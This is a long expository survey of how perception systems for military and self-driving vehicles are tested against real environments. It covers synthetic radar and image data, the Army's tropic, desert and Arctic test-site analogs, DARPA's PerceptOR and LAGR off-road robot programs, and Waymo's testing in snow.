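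Large performance differences between detectors are easier to confirm than small ones. To distinguish A from B in the field with reasonable confidence, using separate images for each, a team would need about 850 independent views of vehicles per detector. Far fewer would show that both are better than C. The simulated snow-lane results described earlier can also be taken fairly seriously as a ranking, because the gap between the camera-based and lidar-based post detectors was very large and has a plausible physical cause. A few drives on a real snowy road would show whether the order holds, but would not establish the exact scores.

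### Radar images in pairs

DSIAC's *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that measured radar images cost too much to collect and label in the quantities machine learning needs, while simulation introduces assumptions into the data. The Air Force Research Laboratory created SAMPLE, which pairs measured images from MSTAR with synthetic ones that have the same vehicle configurations, angles and radar settings. If a classifier gives different answers for the two images in a pair, the simulation is therefore the likely cause.

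Researchers have mostly used SAMPLE for a related problem, training on synthetic images and testing on measured ones. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) studied the hardest version, with no measured images in training. Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled*, tried to make the two kinds of image more alike before training by reducing the grainy noise typical of radar, limiting the number of brightness levels and adjusting the backgrounds. This helped a classifier trained without measured images.

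The need for such processing is evidence that the simulation differs from the real radar. Raeker, Hill and colleagues (2023) likewise report in *Improving SAR ATR using synthetic data via transfer learning* that mismatches have hampered attempts to improve recognition by adding synthetic images to measured ones.

SAMPLE also has the limits of MSTAR. Developers can use it to check how well a simulation reproduces a vehicle on the ground where the original crews recorded it, but it has no measured images taken in snow to check a simulated snowfield against. If a method gives the synthetic images more realistic backgrounds, developers should check that the classifier isn't using those backgrounds to identify vehicles, as some programs did with MSTAR.

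### Tanks from a game engine and an image generator

Simulated images can be useful for training even when they aren't accurate enough for testing. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024) compares two sources of extra images for a program that finds tanks in drone pictures. Unreal Engine, software for building video games, calculates an image from shapes and light. Stable Diffusion, a learned model, makes pictures from written prompts and has no explicit description of the tank or the ground.

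The researchers had 508 real training images, most of which seem to come from the war in Ukraine. They added either 1,254 images from the game engine or 810 from the image generator, and tested every trained model on the same 183 real images. Mixing real and synthetic images in training gave a mean average precision of 0.700 with one source and 0.719 with the other. Training on synthetic images first and real ones afterward gave 0.695 and 0.716. The researchers estimated the improvement from synthetic data at roughly 10 percent. Results were poor when they trained on synthetic images alone or added them after training on real images.

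A difference of 0.019 between the two sources is too small to mean much with 183 test images. The gain over real images alone is more interesting, but the comparison was not quite even. Each training run made 300 passes through its data, so the larger mixed set gave the model about three and a half times as many image presentations as the real set. The researchers kept the best version from each run, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it. Repeating the real images until both runs had the same amount of training would show how much of the gain came from the new images.

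Smoke partly hid some vehicles in the real images, and the researchers found this difficult to reproduce with either the game engine or the image generator. The game engine could add fog, rain and smoke, but this would have taken more computing power and labor than they had. The image generator also produced flawed images, such as tanks without a main gun, and the researchers allowed some of these into the training set.

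Better tools and more computing power have probably reduced some of these difficulties since 2024. The image generators in the 2026 military-vehicle work described earlier can already place particular vehicles in snow or mud. However, a convincing image can't be treated as a measurement, because nothing in an ordinary image generator ensures that snow melts first on a warm engine cover or that shadows match the date.

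### What field data a simulation still needs

Simulation can separate causes that occur together in a field test, such as the desert and the July heat in the Comanche images from Yuma. A simulator could keep the same desert, vehicles and viewing angles and change only the month. Testers could also simulate a rare combination, such as a camouflaged tank in fog just after the first snow, instead of waiting for it to occur.

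The labels are also exact, because the computer records which object produced every pixel. This includes the part of a truck visible behind a bush, which a field team has to check by eye. Once engineers have built a scene, each new hour or season requires mostly computer time, so simulation can fill in thousands of combinations that would be too expensive for any crew to record.

Engineers can check these images only where they have field data. A simulator that correctly reproduces a bare tank at Grayling in October may be wrong about a snow-covered one in Alaska. There is some reason for confidence, because the same heat balance applies in both places and engineers can check parts of the calculation separately. They could test the snow model on an empty field and the vehicle model in autumn, but those tests would miss any effects that arise only when the two combine, such as snow melting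 on a warm hull and refreezing on the tracks.

Field time is therefore most valuable where the simulator's assumptions are least certain. A developer preparing a detector for Alaska might learn more from imaging one truck for three days in patchy, melting snow than from another month in Yuma's clear air, even though the month would produce many more images.

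## 1998 to 2020: matching test sites to operating environments

The Panama Canal Treaty of 1977 required American forces to leave their bases in Panama by December 31, 1999. The Army had to close its Tropic Test Center there and lost access to the forest where it had tested equipment since the 1930s. It still expected to fight in the tropics. According to *Geoenvironmental Characterization of Tropical Environments for Army Materiel and Human Performance Testing*, more than 75 percent of regional conflicts since 1960 had their roots in tropical countries. A new site would be useful only if equipment that worked there also worked in other wet forests, so choosing one required deciding which features of a forest matter to a test.

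### Looking for another Panama

Yuma Proving Ground asked for help from a panel of scientists under the Army Research Office, which completed its first study in 1998. Hannon, King and colleagues, in *Characterizing Extreme Environments for Army Testing*, describe the panel's method, which has eight steps:

1. Testers state what they need to test.
2. Scientists translate those needs into features of climate, ground, plants and animals.
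3. They sort the features into essential ones, desirable ones and ones to avoid.
4. They screen the world for regions that qualify.
5. For each kind of test, they pick out the features that affect it.
6. They choose candidate sites, taking practical matters into account.
7. They rate each site on every feature.
8. They grade each site for each kind of test, using only the features that affect that test.

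The ideal site has 2 to 6 meters of rain a year, with at least 100 millimeters in every month. The average monthly temperature is at least 25 °C (77 °F) and the average humidity at least 75 percent. The forest has a closed canopy and has grown undisturbed for 25 years or more. The panel also wanted streams, deep soil and a nearby coast, and it ruled out places with active volcanoes, frequent landslides or heavy farming.

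Only 16 areas in the world met the essential requirements, and none was under United States jurisdiction. The panel then looked for American sites that could support at least some of the tests. It evaluated eight sites in Hawaii and four in Puerto Rico for each of 17 kinds of test.

Both places are too far north to be hot enough. Their rain falls mainly where the wind pushes moist air up a mountainside, and air cools as it rises, so the wettest ground is also the coolest. None of the 12 sites had a forest with two or three layers of canopy.

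### One site, different grades

For example, the panel rated Schofield Barracks, in central Oahu, on 14 criteria, from 0 (unacceptable) to 3 (ideal). Its East Range begins at 305 meters above sea level and has an average temperature of 21 °C, four degrees below the ideal minimum. The lower part gets 1.2 to 2 meters of rain a year. In the table below, "understory" means the layer of plants beneath the trees.

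| Group | Ratings | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Temperature 1, rainfall 2, humidity 2 | 5 of 9 |
| Plants and animals | Canopy 2, understory 2, forest-floor animals 2 | 6 of 9 |
| Ground | Soils 3, slopes 3, relief 3, streams 3 | 12 of 12 |
| Land and its use | Area 3, ownership and use 3, neighboring use 3, cultural and historical limits 3 | 12 of 12 |
| Total | | 35 of 42 |

Schofield's high score of 35 out of 42, or 83 percent, includes 24 points for the ground and for how the Army can use the land. It earned only 11 of 18 points for climate, plants and animals, the features that make a place tropical.

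The panel therefore graded each kind of test separately. An A requires a 3 on every critical feature, a B mostly 2s, and a C a mix of 2s and 1s. For developmental tests of ground and air sensors, the relevant features are canopy, understory, humidity and rainfall, each rated 2, and temperature, rated 1. The site scores 9 out of 15 and would be adequate with some limits.

Schofield received an A for vehicle mobility. Hannon and colleagues attribute the grade to ratings of 3 on all five critical features (soils, slope, relief, rainfall and streams), but their table gives rainfall a 2. Under a strict reading, the site just misses the A. The contrast with sensors is still large, because the vehicle features total 14 of 15 points.

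The sensor list suits cameras better than the 1979 climatic categories did because it includes canopy and understory, but it omits how much light reaches the forest floor. A forest with one layer of canopy probably lets in more light than one with three, so a camera might work well at Schofield and poorly in Suriname, even if the two places were equally warm and wet.

### A catalog instead of a center

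Because no American site suited every test, the tropic center adopted a "catalog-of-sites" approach, running each kind of test at the best site for it. Between 2000 and 2007, scientists studied sites in Panama, Honduras, Suriname, Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Australia.

The Army held its first tropical test of the Stryker, a wheeled armored vehicle, in Suriname because the facilities in Hawaii, Honduras and Panama were unsuitable for such a heavy vehicle, Inside Defense reports. The Army had to find housing for the testers and build a compound quickly. Schofield, in Hawaii, had received a high grade for vehicle mobility but evidently did not suit every vehicle.

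A catalog of test sites makes sense when testers can run the tests separately, such as leaving a radio to corrode on a coast and driving a truck through mud somewhere else. But a program that spreads its tests over several countries will miss some combinations of stresses.

This is a particular problem for a robot vehicle because its cameras and wheels must handle the same ground at the same time. Schofield would give it realistic slopes and soils but a less realistic forest. If the vehicle drove well there, the testers still would not know whether it could pick out a path under a triple canopy.

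### Yuma and Fort Irwin

The panel's next study covered hot and warm deserts. It classed a desert as hot if its daily high averages more than 30 °C over the year, and as warm if the average is above 20 °C. Its model also included landforms, the share of the ground covered by loose stones, wind, and whether most plants are taller than a meter. Hannon and colleagues applied the model to Yuma and to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, where Army units practice desert warfare.

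| | Yuma | Fort Irwin |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Extremely dry and hot | Dry and warm, generally cooler than the hottest deserts |
| Plants | Some taller scrub and a few trees, mostly in dry stream beds | Small scrub, with almost no larger plants |
| Ground | Many kinds of landform and plenty of stony surfaces | Less variety, though a planned expansion would add landforms and soils |
| Dust from vehicles | Some, where traffic has disturbed the surface | Heavy in places, where years of training have stripped the plants and broken the soil crust |
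| What is missing | Large dune fields and sandy river plains | Large dune fields and sandy river plains |

Yuma's climate is the best match for the hottest deserts, including the Arabian, Saharan, Thar and Australian deserts and the part of Iraq between Basra and Baghdad. But Fort Irwin may be better for testing cameras in convoy dust, because vehicles there can raise about as much dust as American forces met in Iraq and Afghanistan. Neither site has frequent natural dust storms.

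The Desert Research Institute, a nonprofit in Nevada's public university system, later mapped the landforms across all 3,390 square kilometers of Yuma, using satellite images and an existing soil survey (McDonald, Dalldorf and Bacon, 2009, *Landforms and Surface Cover of U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*). Alluvial fans, the sloping aprons of gravel that streams leave at the foot of mountains, cover 46.6 percent of the proving ground. Mountains cover 27.3 percent, active washes 14.3 percent and alluvial plains 8.4 percent. Dunes and two kinds of terrace together cover 0.8 percent, so the proving ground has at most 27 square kilometers of dunes.

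The survey also recorded desert pavement, a single layer of tightly packed stones that forms over fine dust on old, stable surfaces. The stones slowly acquire a dark coating, or varnish, that would be visible to a camera. On the most developed pavement, which covers about a quarter of the proving ground, the varnish is so dark that a geologist has to find an uncoated face to identify the rock. Two alluvial fans made of the same rock can therefore differ considerably in color if one is thousands of years older. A vehicle that breaks through the pavement probably also leaves a paler track, which a detector might learn to associate with vehicles.

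DRI later compared Yuma with the deserts of southwest Asia in a "Catalog of Analogs". The comparison used maps at a scale of 1:750,000, on which one millimeter represents 750 meters. The Yuma survey used 1:50,000, or 50 meters to the millimeter. Planners can use the coarser maps to find a region of Afghanistan with alluvial fans like Yuma's, but most of what is in a vehicle camera's view is much too small to show on them.

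### Redrafting the regulation

The tropic and desert studies each covered one kind of environment. *Natural Environments for Testing and Training*, by Doe, Bailey and colleagues, proposed a worldwide framework based on ecological regions. The framework was meant to let the Army compare the places where it might fight with the bases where it trains and tests.

The framework became the core of a new draft of AR 70-38, finished in December 2008. Ryerson and colleagues explain that the draft divides the world's land into four broad environments: polar, humid temperate, humid tropical and dry. These have 19 subdivisions, 15 of which closely follow the ecological regions. The drafters added humid coastal deserts, coasts, mountains and the sea because these pose special problems for equipment.

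The draft describes the environments with 22 factors, 12 on the atmosphere, eight on the terrain and two on living things. These cover much more than a daily temperature cycle. The tundra entry, for example, lists temperatures from −63 °F to 84 °F, an average of 32 days a year with fog, ice fog or whiteout, lakes and bogs covering half the ground in summer, and vegetation of grass, sedges and brush. It describes snow cover only as "persistent", so a camera designer would know to expect snow but not what a vehicle looks like in it.

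In *Global Physiographic and Climatic Maps to Support Revision of Environmental Testing Guidelines* (2009), McDonald, Bacon and colleagues supplied 15 world maps for the revision, on subjects such as landforms, permafrost, plant cover and wind. They warned against using the maps to study a particular site or to set a maximum or minimum temperature.

That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ryerson and colleagues that places in the same subdivision are directly comparable because they have similar climate, terrain and vegetation. The desert study found that deserts differ greatly in ways that matter to an army. Yuma's subdivision, tropical and subtropical desert, presumably also includes the great dune fields of Arabia, which Yuma cannot reproduce. Testers can reasonably use shared subdivisions to make a first list of candidate sites, but they then have to examine each one.

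### Scoring the risk

The draft also tells planners which conditions to test first. They multiply two ratings, each from 1 to 5:

$$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood of the condition} \times \text{vulnerability of the equipment}$$

A likelihood of 5 means the condition is nearly certain to reach an extreme value for long periods. A risk score of 20 to 25 is high, 12 to 19 is medium, and below 12 is low. The calculation below is for dust and small arms, which have a vulnerability of 4.

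| | Polar | Humid temperate | Dry | Humid tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of dust | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerability of small arms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk | 8 (low) | 12 (medium) | 20 (high) | 4 (low) |

A program manager who can fund only one dust trial should therefore send the rifles to a desert. The method is simple and requires planners to write down their assumptions, so a tester who disagrees with the result can see which rating to dispute.

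A camera needs different vulnerability ratings. Small arms rate only 1 for vulnerability to fog, ice fog and whiteout, so the risk scores for those conditions never exceed 3. If a camera-based detector rated a 5, its risk scores would be 15 in polar and humid temperate regions but only 5 in dry regions, where fog is unlikely. No condition with a likelihood of 1 can score above 5, even if it blinds the system completely.

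Such a low score may be acceptable for a rifle, but less so for a learned detector, because the crew may not notice that fog has degraded its output.

The matrix also scores each factor separately. Ryerson and colleagues recognize that several medium risks could combine into a high one, but the 22 factors make 231 pairs, and the matrix doesn't show which are dangerous. The vulnerability ratings often come from the record of similar equipment, and learned perception systems have a very short record compared with rifles.

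### What the Army adopted in 2020

The draft was due to go to about 70 Army commands for review. The new regulation appeared on June 26, 2020, eleven and a half years after the drafters finished. Its title changed from "Extreme Climatic Conditions" to "Worldwide Use," which reflects the argument that equipment can fail in ordinary mud as well as in record cold.

The statement of purpose in the U.S. Army's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Worldwide Use* (2020) shows that the regulation kept the main idea. It has a worldwide framework of operating environments and a set of analogs, which planners can use to compare areas directly. The statement defines the analogs by climate and terrain and does not mention vegetation. If the environments still follow the ecological regions in the draft, they reflect vegetation indirectly, because plant cover helped define those regions.

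The statement does not mention a risk score either, but testers could use one before the regulation was issued, because the Army's 2015 procedure for testing vehicles in the cold, described earlier, contained a similar matrix.

The regulation defines comparability between two areas by how Army equipment performs in them. This standard is sensible, but it means that a site can be a good analog for one item and a poor one for another. How closely Fort Greely resembles Finland, for example, depends on whether the item is a truck's engine, its tires or its cameras.

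### Similar soil, different pictures

Soil chemistry was the right thing to match when testing how dust jams rifles. McDonald and colleagues report that troops had repeated malfunctions of the M16 and M4. DRI and the U.S. Military Academy traced the jamming to a chemical reaction between desert dust and gun lubricants. Standard chamber tests would have missed the problem because they use ground silica, which is abrasive but does not react. Gilbert quotes Jonathan Olbert, a manager at Yuma Proving Ground, as saying that the soil there resembles Iraq's. Research at Yuma helped DRI recommend a better product for cleaning the rifles.

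A camera needs a different kind of match, in color and in how the dust hangs in the air, because it doesn't react with the dust. Yuma plans to survey some of its sites with drones carrying hyperspectral sensors, which record many narrow bands of light. The surveys are meant to find minerals that affect radio waves, but the images could also help developers compare the color of the ground with that of a distant desert.

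A test site can also become less like the place it represents. Olbert told Gilbert that some of Yuma's rocky, bumpy courses have worn down over decades of use. DRI has mapped them from the air so the proving ground can decide whether to move them. This wear makes driving easier and may also make the road easier for a camera to find.

*Environmental analysis of the Arctic Regions Test Center (ARTC), Alaska*, a DRI study by Kielhofer, Staley and colleagues (2025), assesses how well the center at Fort Greely represents northern Europe. DRI's *Reading the Arctic Landscape* describes a week of summer fieldwork in the same region by Jennifer Kielhofer and Nicholas Patton. They identified floodplains, dunes and wetlands on satellite images, then measured how firm the soil was, partly by dropping a weight onto a metal rod and recording how far the rod sank. They had taken the same measurements there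 the previous winter, and the team also has sites in Finland. DRI calls an Alaskan floodplain an "imperfect, but useful" stand-in for a Nordic or Russian one.

The measurements were meant to help predict where vehicles can drive, and similar soil is a good starting point for that. At one site, however, the researchers found a sand dune about 18,000 years old under what now looks like an ordinary forest. On a soil map, the site might match a bare dune elsewhere, but the two would look very different in camera images.

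The reverse case is more dangerous for a robot vehicle. Two patches of forest can look alike even when one stands on firm sand and the other on wet silt. At some sites, the researchers had to remove more than a foot of spongy plants and roots to reach soil. Software that classifies ground by appearance could learn in one forest that a surface is safe, then steer the vehicle into a bog that looks the same in another.

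The trees also differ. Black spruce, which Kielhofer treats as a good sign of permafrost in Alaska, is a North American species, whereas Finland's conifer forests are mostly Scots pine and Norway spruce. A detector trained to separate green vehicles from black spruce may therefore do worse among pines.

Camouflage designers have dealt with this problem for much longer than developers of learned perception. Hepfinger, Stewardson and colleagues write in *Soldier Camouflage for Operation Enduring Freedom (OEF)* that camouflage development has historically begun after troops deployed to a new theater and found that its terrain was different. McDonald and colleagues report that the researchers who later looked for camouflage test sites used their own ranking of environmental features.

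The Army considered appearance when choosing at least one winter test site. Soldier Systems' *Military Overwhites Put to the Test at Tobyhanna Army Depot* describes a January trial in Pennsylvania of white uniforms meant to hide soldiers from various sensors. The Army Corps of Engineers had found that the depot's terrain resembled possible battlefields in the Baltic region.

In late January, the noon sun stands about 30 degrees above the horizon at Tobyhanna, Pennsylvania, and about 14 degrees at Riga, Latvia, so a six-foot soldier on level snow casts a shadow of about 10 feet at Tobyhanna and 24 feet at Riga. Testers can largely correct for this difference by working early or late in the day, when the Pennsylvania sun is just as low. They have less control over the snow, and they can't change the trees.

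DRI's pairs of sites suggest a more direct check. A team could park the same truck in an Alaskan clearing and a Finnish one, under similar snow and sun, and run one detector on both sets of images. If the detector missed the truck and raised false alarms about equally often in both places, Fort Greely would be a good analog for that detector. The team would have to repeat the comparison for another detector, which might depend on different details of the scene.

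## 2001 to 2008: robot vehicles on terrain they had not seen

Between 2001 and 2008, DARPA tested robot vehicles on courses their developers had not seen, because a robot that drives well on its developers' own land may fail elsewhere. Two forests can look alike to a camera and still differ in ways that stop a vehicle. The two main programs were PerceptOR (Perception for Off-Road Robotics) and LAGR (Learning Applied to Ground Robots).

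### Grass, ditches and water

Off road, an object's shape is a poor guide to whether a vehicle can cross it. A clump of tall grass may be as high and wide as a rock, but a vehicle can drive through the grass. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, notes that a vehicle unable to tell them apart could swerve wildly across a field to avoid harmless clumps.

Ditches cause the opposite error, because from a distance they can look like open ground. Suppose a camera stands 1.5 meters above flat ground. A rock half a meter high, 20 meters away, fills an angle of about 25 milliradians. For a ditch of width $w$ at distance $R$, seen from height $h$, the angle is roughly

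$$\frac{h\,w}{R\,(R+w)}$$

A ditch half a meter wide at the same distance spans only 1.8 milliradians. If each pixel covers 3 milliradians, the rock is about eight pixels high and the ditch less than one. At 5 meters the ditch covers nine pixels, but a vehicle moving at 3 meters a second then has less than two seconds to stop.

The 3-milliradian pixel comes from a perception system that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built for one of the PerceptOR vehicles. Rankin, Bergh and colleagues describe its cameras and software in *Passive perception system for day/night autonomous off-road navigation*. They also tried to detect water, which can look like smooth ground, with a short-wave infrared camera, but concluded that the method was unlikely to work beyond a couple of meters.

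The system measured distance by stereo vision. Two cameras side by side record the same scene, and software finds matching patches in the two images. The nearer an object is, the more its position shifts between them. The error in the measured distance is

$$\sigma_R = \frac{k\,\theta\,R^2}{B}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle each pixel covers, $B$ is the distance between the cameras, and $k$ is the fraction of a pixel to which the software can match the patches. With the cameras close together, the error was about 1 meter at 12 meters, so it would be about 4 meters at 24. Setting the cameras farther apart made the measurement five times finer, but the two views then differed more and the software found fewer matches in dense vegetation.

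Tall, thin plants were especially difficult. The software matched patches seven pixels wide, which cover about 21 centimeters at 10 meters. A patch that size can include several stalks and the background between them, all at different distances, so it may have no good match.

### PerceptOR

DARPA ran PerceptOR from March 2001 to March 2004 as part of the Army's Future Combat Systems program. Four contractors began the program, and DARPA eliminated some of them at the beginning of the second and third years. Engineers wrote most of the driving rules by hand, although some of the software classified terrain by its color or temperature.

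*The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments that differed from the usual demonstration at the end of a program. A group independent of the developers ran them, and teams received little advance information about the courses and could not rehearse on them. Remote operators could not see a course until testing on it had finished.

The vehicles made 296 runs, covering 130 kilometers in 110 hours, an average of about 440 meters and 22 minutes per run. *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments* (Kelly, Stentz and colleagues, 2006) lists the measures as level of autonomy, success in reaching waypoints, failure rate, speed and communications bandwidth. Bandwidth matters because an operator who sends a robot constant commands is doing much of its work.

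Over the program, emergency stops per kilometer fell by a factor of 22. Data sent to the vehicles per kilometer fell by a factor of 46, while data sent back fell by only a factor of 3. Operators were apparently giving far fewer instructions but still monitoring the vehicles closely.

Better software may not account for all of the improvement. Dropping contractors could raise the average even if the remaining vehicles did not improve, and later courses may have been easier or harder than earlier ones. These effects probably do not explain all of a 22-fold improvement, but rerunning the first year's software on the last year's courses would have shown how much they contributed.

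By the end, the most reliable system typically traveled at 66 centimeters a second in desert terrain, about half walking pace, and covered 90 percent of the distance autonomously. The other 10 percent probably included the most difficult ground, so the vehicle might not have finished nine courses out of ten by itself.

### A forest in Virginia and a desert in Arizona

The final year's evaluations included Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia and Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The team using the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's cameras had collected data at Fort Polk in Louisiana and at several places in Colorado, some near the lead contractor's offices. To prepare for cluttered terrain such as the Virginia forest, the laboratory removed three sensors from its camera housing and added a third color camera, so that operators could choose narrow or wide spacing between the cameras.

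The operator also had to set the obstacle detector's sensitivity. The "liberal" setting let the vehicle push through small bushes and suited places with few or no ditches. The "conservative" setting was for steep slopes and drop-offs. Operators found switching between them tedious, and Rankin and colleagues suggest that software could do it. But neither setting would suit a meadow crossed by a ditch. A team that tested only on open, dry land could use one setting throughout and never discover this conflict.

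At Yuma, the vehicle detected a drop-off using only its cameras and steered away from it. Several other conditions caused trouble during the program.

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Dense, tall, thin plants | Stereo matching was poor, and the system often failed to detect fallen trees and stumps behind them |
| Low branches | They hit the camera housing and knocked its motorized mount out of control. The software also confused low branches with ground cover |
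| Rain and wet plants | Moisture collected on the camera windows |
| Sun | It shone into the cameras as the mount turned |
| Cool weather | One of the thermal cameras gave noisy images with little contrast |
| Certain times of day | Sandy soil and vegetation looked alike in two infrared bands |
| Heat at Yuma | The main processor board failed, and the team replaced it with a slower one |

The air inside the computer's enclosure at Yuma had risen above 115 °F (46 °C). A climatic chamber could have revealed this heat problem, but not the problem with grass.

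The forest and desert tests differed in more than terrain, so they weren't a controlled comparison. At Yuma, the desert site, the computer produced terrain maps at half the rate it had in the forest, because the team had added software to analyze slopes, record data and send images. A rollover and repeated resets probably also put the camera mount out of alignment, which blurred the map on the last day. If the vehicle drove worse at Yuma that day, the desert may not have been the cause.

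### LAGR: the same robot for every team

Each PerceptOR team had its own vehicle, so a better score could come from better software or better hardware. DARPA removed the hardware difference when it started LAGR in 2004. Each of eight teams received two identical 100-kilogram robots, according to *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007). Each robot had two pairs of stereo cameras, a satellite receiver, motion sensors, a bumper that detected collisions and four computers. Carnegie Mellon University built the robots and delivered the first 12 in seven months, according to the university's *Learning Robots*.

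The teams developed software on their own grounds and sent it to DARPA about once a month. Government testers loaded it onto an identical robot and ran it on a course about 100 meters long. They changed the course every month so that nobody could tune a program to its particular trees and gaps. About 70 percent of the tests took place at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, and the others in Hanover, New Hampshire, and San Antonio, Texas. Teams watched live video and afterward received complete logs of every team's runs.

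Changing the course created a problem of its own, because a slower time might only mean a harder course. DARPA therefore also ran standard software, left over from PerceptOR, on every course and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{speed of the team's software}}{\text{speed of the standard software}}$$

Dividing the standard software's time by the team's corrects well for rough ground that slows every program equally, but less well for courses that pose different problems. If both programs cross an open lawn in 80 seconds, the score is 1. If the standard software then drives into a dead end on another course and needs 400 seconds, while the team's software avoids it and finishes in 110, the score is 3.6, even though the team has changed nothing. Rising scores could therefore mean that the team's software improved or that the courses had more dead ends.

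To enter the second 18-month phase, a team had to beat the standard software by 10 percent on two of three final tests. All eight teams did, with speeds from 1.2 to 2.2 times the standard. Because DARPA set a fixed threshold rather than limiting the number of places, teams had less reason to keep their methods secret. In the second phase, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined the teams' best software into a shared controller. NIST's *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)* reports 27 tests in all.

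Jackel and colleagues compare these results with an earlier National Academies finding that off-road speed had taken a decade to double. They conclude that LAGR cut that time to less than 36 months. Jackel created the program, and the claim is generous, since the slowest team improved on the standard by only 20 percent. The robots also couldn't drive over solid obstacles higher than about 5 centimeters, so their speeds are hard to compare with those of larger vehicles. All these scores are now out of date because, according to DARPA, vehicles in its later RACER program can drive faster and in more complex terrain. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) traces RACER to PerceptOR.

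### Learning distant ground from nearby ground

Scientific American reports that before LAGR, most mobile robots could map only about 25 feet (7.6 meters) around them, which Jackel compared to driving in dense fog. A robot with such a short range may enter a gap between bushes before it can detect that the gap has no exit. According to Carnegie Mellon University, one PerceptOR team sent a small unmanned helicopter ahead to look for hazards. LAGR teams had only the robot's own cameras, which could record a distant tree line but not accurately measure how far away it was.

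Near-to-far learning uses the ground the robot can measure to interpret the ground it cannot. With stereo cameras, it works as follows:

1. The software measures the shape of the nearby ground and marks each part as drivable or as an obstacle.
2. It finds the image pixels that correspond to each part and gives them the same label.
3. It records the color and texture of the labeled pixels.
4. It trains a classifier to predict the label from color and texture alone.
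5. It applies the classifier to distant parts of the image, where stereo is unreliable.
6. The robot plans a route using both results, then repeats the process as it moves, so the classifier keeps up with the changing scene.

A simple classifier could compare a distant patch's color with the average colors of nearby ground and nearby obstacles. In the invented example below, the robot is on a tan path between dark green bushes. The distance between two colors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their red, green and blue values.

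| Distant patch | Red, green, blue | Distance from nearby path (150, 130, 90) | Distance from nearby bushes (60, 90, 50) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path in sunlight | 140, 125, 95 | 12 | 98 | Drivable |
| Same path in shade | 70, 65, 50 | 111 | 27 | Obstacle |

The robot learned to recognize tan paths without being programmed to, and in a place where the paths are gray it would learn gray instead. This directly addresses distribution shift, because the training images come from the place where the robot is driving. But the classifier mistakes the shaded path for a bush, and will keep doing so until the robot has measured some shaded ground nearby. The robot also can't learn about water from a lawn with no water on it.

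Errors in the nearby labels also spread to distant terrain. If stereo marks tall grass as solid, the classifier will rule out every distant patch of grass. If the robot pushes through grass and its bumper registers no collision, it has evidence that the label was wrong. A person can also correct the labels. In *Fast Incremental Learning for Off-Road Robot Navigation* (2016), a human labeled areas in one or a few images, and the software used those labels to classify many other images from the same environment. It classified ground with scattered small plants as drivable, where stereo alone would have found obstacles.

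Distance changes how ground looks, because haze dulls its color and a single pixel may cover a whole tuft of grass. *Learning-on-the-Drive* (2023) addresses this by saving earlier camera images and labeling them later. As the vehicle moves forward, its lidar measures ground that was far away when the camera recorded it, and the software adds those labels to the old image. This extends accurate labels from 30 meters to as much as 100 meters along the path the vehicle has driven. The classifier can then learn how ground looks from far away, but only after the vehicle has reached that ground.

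Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal* (2009) that their LAGR robot could typically reach a goal several hundred meters away using mainly stereo vision. That distance is several times the length of a DARPA test course, but the claim is the developers' own assessment.

### The desert races

DARPA's Grand Challenge races of 2004 and 2005 were a narrower test of perception than LAGR, though much longer. *MITRE Meteor*, by Grabowski, Weatherly and colleagues, describes the goal as completing a 132-mile off-road course, more than a thousand times as long as a LAGR course. In 2005, vehicles drove more than 100 kilometers at high speed.

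Jackel and colleagues nevertheless class the 2005 race as road navigation. Waypoints defined the route to within a few meters, and the route had few obstacles. Staying on the road and avoiding hazards for hours was still difficult, but the organizers had already found a passable way through the desert. In LAGR, the robot had to find its own way, and the direct line to the goal could lead into a dead end.

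Both races also took place in a desert, so they didn't test how a vehicle would cope with snow, wet leaves or a forest canopy. A race with equally detailed waypoints in a Virginia forest would have tested how vegetation and shade affect perception. To test route-finding as well, DARPA would have had to remove most of the waypoints.

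## Since the 2010s: civilian self-driving programs in winter and bad weather

The civilian self-driving programs that followed DARPA's desert races also found winter difficult. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) describes its earlier markets as warm-weather cities such as Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company first tested in winter conditions in 2012 and was still testing in snow in November 2026, more than two months after it opened a service in Denver.

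### Following the snow

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads can travel to find snow, while the Army's Alaskan center depends on local weather. Waymo's engineers drove modified Lexus cars around Lake Tahoe in 2012, as Fortune (2017) reports, and returned with minivans in March 2017 to collect snow data for training the software. Ford had already publicized its winter tests in Michigan. Waymo began testing there later in 2017, according to Fortune (2017), with a safety driver ready to take over.

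In August 2024 Waymo announced winter tests in the California mountain town of Truckee, in Upstate New York and across Michigan. Jalopnik's *Chasing Winter Storms Will Be A Frigid Nightmare For Waymo* notes that Upstate New York and Michigan are known for lake-effect snow, in which storms strengthen over the relatively warm Great Lakes and can drop more than an inch of snow an hour on a small area.

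Earlier winter trips had influenced the hardware of Waymo's sixth-generation system. Waymo (2024) gave every sensor its own way to keep its view clear, and built in extra range so that the sensors would still work well enough in bad weather.

In July 2025 a company representative acknowledged that Waymo had not yet validated driverless operation with snow on the ground, as The Denver Gazette (2025) reports. By October the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). That is a lot of training data, but it is weak evidence of safety. If cars drive $n$ miles without a serious crash, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that

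$$\text{crash rate} < \frac{3}{n} \text{ per mile}$$

Sixty thousand miles without a serious crash would therefore show only that such crashes happen less than once every 20,000 miles, and human drivers have them far less often than that. A specialist was probably at the wheel for many of those miles and may have prevented some crashes.

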